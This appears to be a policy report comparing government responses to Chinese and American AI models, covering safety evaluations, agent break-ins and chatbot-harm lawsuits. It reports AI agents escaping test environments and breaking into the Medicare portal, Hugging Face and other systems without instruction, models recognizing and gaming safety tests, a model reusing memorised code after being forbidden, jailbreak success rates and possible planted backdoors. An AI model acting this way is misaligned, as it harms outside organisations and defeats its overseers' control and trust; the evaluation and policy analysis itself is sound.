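Later results were less one-sided. In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had released the month before. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then used software to devise new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. It answered sensitive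 biology questions more often than the American models. When CAISI asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so these faults would remain if an American company did the same. It tested the American models through their makers' services, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's added filters switched on. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and paying for Claude. But it can't separate the effects of Chinese development and open weights, because the American models in the safeguard tests were closed. The 2025 evaluation was better in this respect because it included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes.

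A test by the network company Cisco suggests that this distinction matters. In January 2025, Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all of them worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* lists this result among the evidence against DeepSeek. The same prompts worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview. No agency banned Llama over this, and in September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, made Meta's Llama models available to agencies, though by then Meta had released newer versions. A country rule makes most sense if models from one country resemble each other more than they resemble models from other countries. In Cisco's test, Llama's rate was 4 percentage points from R1's and 70 from o1-preview's, though the test covered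 only refusals.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so with Z.ai's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI notes that users can bypass the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves, which would include American models. A company hosting a Chinese model could add its own filters, but CAISI did not test how well that works.

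### Kimi K3 and skill at hacking

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack computers. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights came out. The White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Claude while the institutes did this work.

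One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model has to build an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack, and scores points for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never reached it, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

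The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The simulated company had no staff defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real attack would be harder.

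The evaluators turned off the American makers' filters to measure the most the models could do, and without the filters the American models were more dangerous. But the public can't use those models unfiltered, and K3's own refusals did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A ranking of the models by risk would depend on how much weight is given to what they can do and how much to how well their safeguards work.

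CAISI also combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the others. Small differences deserve little weight, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

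The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was stronger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its refusals 64 to 100% of the time in their simulated tests, but none worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evaluators agreed about the model's ability. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

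Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so benchmarks built on public software may overstate the ability of both Chinese and American models.

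American companies still reach each level of hacking skill first. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. If hacking skill alone were the reason to restrict a model, the strongest American models would be restricted first. The better argument against GLM-5.3 is that nobody can add a filter to every copy or withdraw the model. It would apply equally to an American open-weight model with the same skills.

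### Answers on Chinese politics

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI also asked the models 190 politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims promoted by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. The share of such answers was still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In November 2025, CAISI found about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

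Running the weights locally doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from training. The bias hardly matters for a chatbot that changes hotel bookings, but it matters more for a search engine or a school, especially one that serves Chinese speakers. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

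CAISI also tested American models, but only for the claims of one foreign party. A model could pass and still repeat another government's claims or favour its own maker. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, in this respect. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, comes closer to an even-handed test. It adds DeepSeek to a foreign-policy benchmark that CSIS had already used on other models, including American ones, and recommends that national security organisations keep testing the models they use.

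### Code written after sensitive cues

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published either the study behind Senator Cotton's worry about defence software or a closely related one. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer. They told R1, for example, that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of the description and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

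Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

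The highest rate, 27.2%, represents 68 vulnerable programs among the 250 answers to one version of the description. With 121 versions, the worst would look bad partly by chance, so that figure is uncertain. The pattern is more convincing, because the cues that lowered quality were subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which chance is unlikely to explain.

Critics of DeepSeek drew a stronger conclusion than CrowdStrike. FDD (2025) wrote that China's leading models "act on" the party line, and VentureBeat accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's values had accidentally taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this spilled over into the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent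 misalignment.

CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so a company that runs R1 itself would have the same problem. CrowdStrike also tested two unnamed Western open models whose sizes match Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It gives detailed figures for the effect of the cues only for DeepSeek, and says that other models may have their own triggers. Because all these weights are public, anyone could repeat the test and try cues that an American or European developer might have made sensitive by accident.

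### Two proposals for using tests

In the summer of 2026, after K3's release, the online journal Just Security published two proposals for basing policy on tests. One of them, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), would apply the same tests to every model, wherever its maker is based. A model could enter the American market after passing tests of whether it could help with hacking, help with biological weapons, or escape human control. Testing would continue afterwards, and the regulator could withdraw a model if a new flaw appeared.

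The tester might be a government-supervised industry body, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or a network of auditors vetted by CAISI. The proposal responds to the objection that China would refuse to submit its models by citing China's own approval rule for chatbots. Later, an international agency could do the testing so that neither government judged the other's companies.

Remler proposes a different sequence in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CAISI would first test Chinese models and publish the results quickly. NIST would then write standards for trustworthy models. Cloud companies and business customers could adopt these standards voluntarily, and federal buyers could later require them. The Commerce Department would use the test results to justify restrictions under its ICTS rules, either on individual companies, as with Kaspersky, or on a category of product, as with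 connected cars. He argues that restrictions backed by published evidence would be more credible to allies and more likely to survive in court.

Both authors would rely on evidence rather than assertion, but they disagree about what should follow from it. Under the neutral rule, a Chinese model that passes the tests can be sold. Remler also says any model that met the standards would count as safe, but his standards include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which is close to a nationality test in practice. He predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The GLM-5.2 results had already partly weakened that prediction, because the model resisted every public hijacking attack, though it would probably have failed on biology and exploits.

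His stronger argument is about missing information. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and nine of those had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested others privately. American hosts don't supply the missing results. Remler found that Microsoft was the only large cloud company that had publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, R1, and that Microsoft's documentation now leaves evaluating such models to the customer.

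Testing would have to be much faster to guide buyers. Remler's proposal builds on a report of his that called for a published risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI took 22 days for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3. Its assessment of K3 took a week but covered only hacking. Lack of money is one cause of the delays, and Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Politics is another cause. He recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

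A country-neutral rule is hard to apply to open-weight models. If the test covers a model's refusals, a skilled user can remove them after the model passes. If it covers what the model could do without refusals, any sufficiently capable open-weight model fails, including future American ones, and the rule becomes a ban on publishing strong models. A regulator could avoid this by testing the service instead of the weights. Amazon, for example, would have to show that K3 was safe with Amazon's filters around it. But anyone could still download the weights, so the rule would protect the customers of American hosts and do little against criminals.

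Neutral testing may already be starting on a small scale in government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations for USAi, a General Services Administration platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. A good score could not help DeepSeek there, because the Homeland Security order excludes it.

### What a test can't see

The main objection to replacing country rules with tests is that a service could become dangerous after passing them. DeepSeek's hosted service could pass every benchmark and then receive a secret order from Chinese intelligence. The company could hand over stored prompts without changing the model, or it could replace the model, since a hosted service runs whatever version its provider chooses. Tests of the model's answers don't measure the company's ability to do either, which is why the Commerce Department considered Kaspersky's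 Russian jurisdiction more important than the quality of its software.

A developer's power over a model depends on who hosts the model. When an American company hosts K3 itself, Moonshot can neither read the prompts nor change the weights, which almost completely addresses the fear that it could later be ordered to do so. Test results also stay valid for longer, because the company runs the same file that the testers examined. This is harder to guarantee for closed American models, whose makers can update them at any time.

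Commercial ties could weaken this reply a little. K3's licence requires any firm that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and customers might never see the terms. An agreement that included technical support or usage reports might give Beijing access, though one that covered only payment would not, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for the text.

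Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because a state could order a developer to plant a backdoor before publishing the weights, and the backdoor would remain in locally hosted copies. The House committees warn that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's researchers found an effect that ordinary benchmarks had missed, but only because they could guess which subjects to try. Such guessing is unlikely to find a deliberate backdoor.

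Models have also begun to recognize when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate its safety. American models recognize tests at least as often, so the problem weakens tests in general and gives no particular reason to distrust the Chinese results.

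The possibility of a backdoor justifies more caution with some uses than others. A backdoor can do great damage if the model writes code for weapons or controls a power grid, but very little if it answers questions about a holiday rental and has no access to anything else. Companies can reduce the danger by checking the code a model writes and limiting what it can reach. These precautions also help against accidental faults in American models, but an agency with military secrets could reasonably decide they aren't enough and refuse Chinese weights altogether.

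A government can also judge a country's power over companies by a neutral standard. European privacy law has a similar test, which is whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately. The EU's highest court applied this test to the United States and struck down two data-transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American agencies had too much access to the data. Washington could check whether each provider's government can secretly demand customers' data without an independent court to stop it. DeepSeek would almost certainly fail, and so might services from American allies.

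Tests and country rules would then serve different purposes. A government could refuse DeepSeek's app because its operator must obey Chinese law, without claiming that the model is worse than Llama. It could test open weights like any other software and keep untrusted ones away from the most sensitive work. The Czech warning already makes part of this distinction by exempting models run locally.

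## How did governments respond when American AI agents broke into outside systems?

The case against DeepSeek mostly concerned what the company or the Chinese state might do. In 2026, American AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, models that can browse websites and run code on their own, had already broken into other organisations' computers. One of the victims was the Australian government, which had barred DeepSeek from its own systems 16 months earlier. Anthony Albanese was prime minister in both cases.

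Australia cited no incident when it barred DeepSeek, and Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called its approach "country-agnostic". The OpenAI case is a partial test of that claim.

### What happened at the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into the non-public part of a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Researchers could use the site to look up total spending on treatments and medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare,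 another government body.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or login details. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, but officials depended on OpenAI for much of what they knew. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident of what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

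OpenAI's security staff had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia noticed. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and Albanese made it public on 24 September. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

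Australian ministers were angrier about OpenAI's conduct than about the damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Prime Minister Albanese considered the breach serious, but said it was not "malicious" and that there was no evidence of harm. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

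Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, not just the Medicare portal. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents acted in ways their users had not intended. These totals include only what OpenAI had found and reported. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

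### Australia's response

Services Australia's portal closed, and the government moved the data to more secure systems. Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his own department, to find out whether OpenAI had broken any laws and to look for gaps in the rules on AI-related cyber incidents and on the government's own use of AI models. Government agencies carried out a separate "rapid review".

Albanese said investigators would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, which OpenAI sponsors, said "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. That is hard to prove against a company whose software did something nobody had told it to do.

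A parliamentary committee on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon, who opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notification in future, a review of agent testing back to November 2025, and closer monitoring of new models during training, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

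Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for unauthorised access by its own models to Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

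The breach most likely added security and reporting duties to a law the government was already planning. Albanese had announced national AI standards in July, before the government knew of the breach, and planned to bring a bill to parliament in early 2027. The July plan emphasised data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creative work. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that parliament appointed the AI committee on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the November duties as a response to the Medicare incident.

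Accounts of the November package mention no ban on OpenAI's products on government devices and no restriction on its government contracts. The taskforce could still have recommended such measures, because its remit included the government's use of AI models, but ministers talked mainly about regulating AI developers. Before the breach, the government had been moving towards OpenAI's products. Startup Daily reported a new government contract with OpenAI in the same week that officials issued guidance on public AI tools, which encouraged staff to use ChatGPT for information up to the "OFFICIAL" level. That level covers routine government business.

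| | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known conduct | No incident cited | Agents accessed data in at least five government websites |
| Main worry | A foreign state could obtain officials' data | Agents got past access controls and the company reported it late |
| First restriction or rule | Removal from federal systems, 15 days after R1's release | New duties announced about seven weeks after the breach became public, law planned for 2027 |
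| Who has to comply | Federal agencies | Developers of advanced models operating in Australia |
| Public use | Still allowed | Still allowed |

It is hard to say which company Australia treated more harshly. DeepSeek lost a group of customers in Australia but had no further obligations to the government. OpenAI kept its customers, but a planned law would require it to open its models to outside evaluators and expose it to penalties. That law could cost OpenAI much more than a device rule would, but parliament had yet to pass it, while the restriction on DeepSeek applied at once.

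Australian officials also used security language about American companies. In his July speech, Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Most such companies in AI are American. Here the security argument accompanied proposals for regulation rather than exclusion.

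### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the European Commission

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after a more prominent break-in at Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to store and share AI models and code. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models were responsible for that break-in. Two models had escaped from a closed testing environment and got into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

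Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations, which it did not name. Google's Gemini also got into several systems by guessing login details. Because the incidents involved three leading American developers, they are harder to blame on one company's carelessness.

The European Commission's AI Office had gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

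On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

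The Commission may not have jurisdiction over the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers doubted that the Act applied, though Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to attack real companies. The companies could reasonably argue that an accident during a test doesn't put a model on the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption protects work inside a laboratory, and that the tests stopped being internal once the agents reached someone else's servers.

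Italy's privacy regulator had moved much faster against DeepSeek than the Commission did over the break-ins, but the difference is poor evidence of favouritism towards American companies. DeepSeek was collecting Italians' data at the time, under a law that plainly covered the service. The Commission was responding to past break-ins by models under test, and its enforcement powers began only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

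The U.S. government's harshest measure against either company was the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which came before these disclosures and resulted from a dispute over contract terms.

### What would a ban on ChatGPT have done?

Deleting ChatGPT from every government phone would not have protected the Medicare portal. Device rules control what officials send to a provider, but the agent entered through a public website, and no Australian official had sent it anything. Closing the portal addressed the danger directly. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should also spend more on protecting their websites. This advice suited Kwon's company, whose agent had got in, but other people could deliberately use agents to exploit the same weaknesses.

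The lack of a device rule therefore doesn't by itself prove a double standard. Officials had also ordered repairs rather than removal for the flaw in Cisco's equipment. A fair comparison would require a Chinese company's agent that broke into a government website, or an American chatbot that sent officials' prompts to a government Australia distrusts.

Limiting purchases from OpenAI would have made more sense than a device rule. Governments rely on suppliers to report problems quickly, and OpenAI had waited at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after its security staff recorded it. An agency could reasonably fear the same delay if OpenAI leaked something officials had typed into ChatGPT. The government could also have suspended new contracts until OpenAI met certain conditions, much as Italy's regulator suspended ChatGPT in 2023 until the company made changes.

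### Why did OpenAI keep its access?

Australia has often accepted quarrels with the United States, although their close military alliance may have made ministers want to avoid one this time. It bars children under 16 from social media accounts and has imposed levies on platforms that carry Australian news, and both policies angered the Trump administration. It also refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass copyright law when training their models. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, thought the government had decided that public concern about AI mattered more than any American backlash, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The planned law would also heavily affect American companies.

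Australia's alliance with the United States better explains why officials feared DeepSeek before it had done anything. American and Chinese law can both compel companies to disclose data, but Australia already shares intelligence with the United States and does not expect it to use Australian officials' prompts against Australia. A "country-agnostic" test of what a government could make a company do, and how much that would hurt Australia, can therefore give different results for China and the United States.

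The Australian government also had economic reasons to maintain good relations with OpenAI. The company is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for a larger one in Queensland. Economists expect data-centre construction in Australia to be worth A$150 billion by 2030. DeepSeek had made no comparable commitment, and its app had been well known for only about a week when Australia removed it, so few officials can have needed it for their work.

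The government had leverage too, because the two data centres were still waiting for official approval when the breach became public. Agencies could probably have managed without the newest models. The Department of Home Affairs had told them earlier in 2026 that they did not need "the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That advice was about cyber defence, though, and agencies use chatbots for much else.

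Agencies could have dropped only OpenAI and switched to Claude or Gemini. But a rule based on conduct would have applied to those products too, because Anthropic's and Google's models had also broken into outside systems. Banning all three companies would have removed most of the leading AI models from government work. No minister gave this as a reason, so this explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the American government's reluctance to take cheap Chinese models away from businesses.

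Albanese's remark that the breach was not malicious suggests that intent mattered to him. The distinction is sensible because a company embarrassed by an accident usually wants to prevent another, while a spy wants to avoid detection. But DeepSeek had not harmed Australia on purpose either, so officials were comparing an American accident with something China might decide to do later.

The absence of intent also alarmed ministers. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," Marles said. An agent that breaks in without instructions is evidence that its maker can't reliably control it, and more than 100 organisations were notified, too many to dismiss as a single slip. Although officials had good reason to treat OpenAI differently from a spy, they had much less reason to trust its controls.

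The Australian government became friendlier after OpenAI apologised. On 24 September, Albanese called the way OpenAI informed the government unacceptable. Five days later, responding to the apology, he told reporters that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became known, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But the apology can't fully explain the lack of a ban, because ministers were already talking about new laws and possible charges before it.

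OpenAI's earlier silence counted against it. Marles had met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together on advanced models, weeks after OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. But the government had a reason not to punish a company severely for a breach it had reported itself, since other companies might then hide theirs. A legal duty to report, with penalties for silence, would reduce that problem. DeepSeek could not earn leniency by reporting a breach, because nobody had accused it of an incident in Australia that it could disclose.

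Australia had more influence over OpenAI than over DeepSeek because OpenAI wanted data centres and government customers in the country. OpenAI flew a senior executive to Sydney to answer questions. Australian firms had to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but policy experts told Reuters that the government might need a similar rule for AI companies whose products cause one. A government can write rules for a company that wants to operate in the country and expect it to comply, but it can do much less to a company with no local business, apart from refusing to use its products.

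This explains why Australia chose to regulate OpenAI, but not why it declined to restrict its own use of ChatGPT, which it could have done without any power over the company. That seems better explained by dependence and by the fact that a device rule would not have prevented the breach. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a system and the company promptly reported it and apologized, Australia's response would show how much nationality mattered. Australian officials would probably doubt such a report more than they doubted OpenAI's, because Chinese law requires companies to keep intelligence work secret.

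## What has been done about AI services that harm their users?

OpenAI's agent broke into a government website and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. Families and state attorneys general accuse American chatbots of worse, including encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. Some governments have restricted chatbots without describing them as a threat to the state. Italy shut out two American chatbots in 2023, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked a third in January 2026, and New York and California passed laws on chatbots in general. If restrictions depended on security framing, the makers would have faced little more than bad publicity, which is close to what happened at the federal level in the United States.

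### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them written by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long and intimate conversations with its chatbots before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, traces the case through the court docket for the app company Veisund.

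In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The company had argued that free-speech law protects whatever a chatbot writes. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, subject to the law on defective goods, for claims about defects such as missing age checks but not for claims about ideas the app expressed. This approach lets a family sue over how a company built its chatbot without asking a court to penalize the company for what the chatbot said.

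No court took the reasoning further, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and Garcia dropped the case for good on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way, and the terms are not on the docket. Moen found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

The lawsuits still hurt Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). It cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", though it had also struggled to earn money. A device rule like those against DeepSeek costs a company far less. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, although no court or regulator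 had ordered it to.

The cases against OpenAI are newer and more numerous. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Dozens of private suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have gathered many of the suits into one proceeding.

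It is hard to tell how often a chatbot causes such a death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it. The figure shows how many vulnerable people depend on the product's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the product is dangerous.

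State governments have now joined the families in suing AI companies. Kentucky filed the first state suit against a companion-chatbot company, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued it in their own courts on 14 October, a month after the Canadian province of British Columbia did. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

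The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe while the product gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can therefore use consumer law against conduct that looks more like a security problem.

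OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so to learn or get things done. Those figures are a good argument against taking ChatGPT away from teenagers, but a weak answer to the lawsuits, which concern a small number of heavy users whose use doesn't show up in an average.

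The states have a recent success to follow. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial at which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), an early report that gave a slightly lower figure. Dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023, so the settlement took nearly three years. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in 2029.

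### State laws on companion chatbots

Legislators moved faster than the courts. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI, make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts, and refer those users to a crisis service. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

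California's law followed on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operating a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, without also having to convince a court that software is a defective product.

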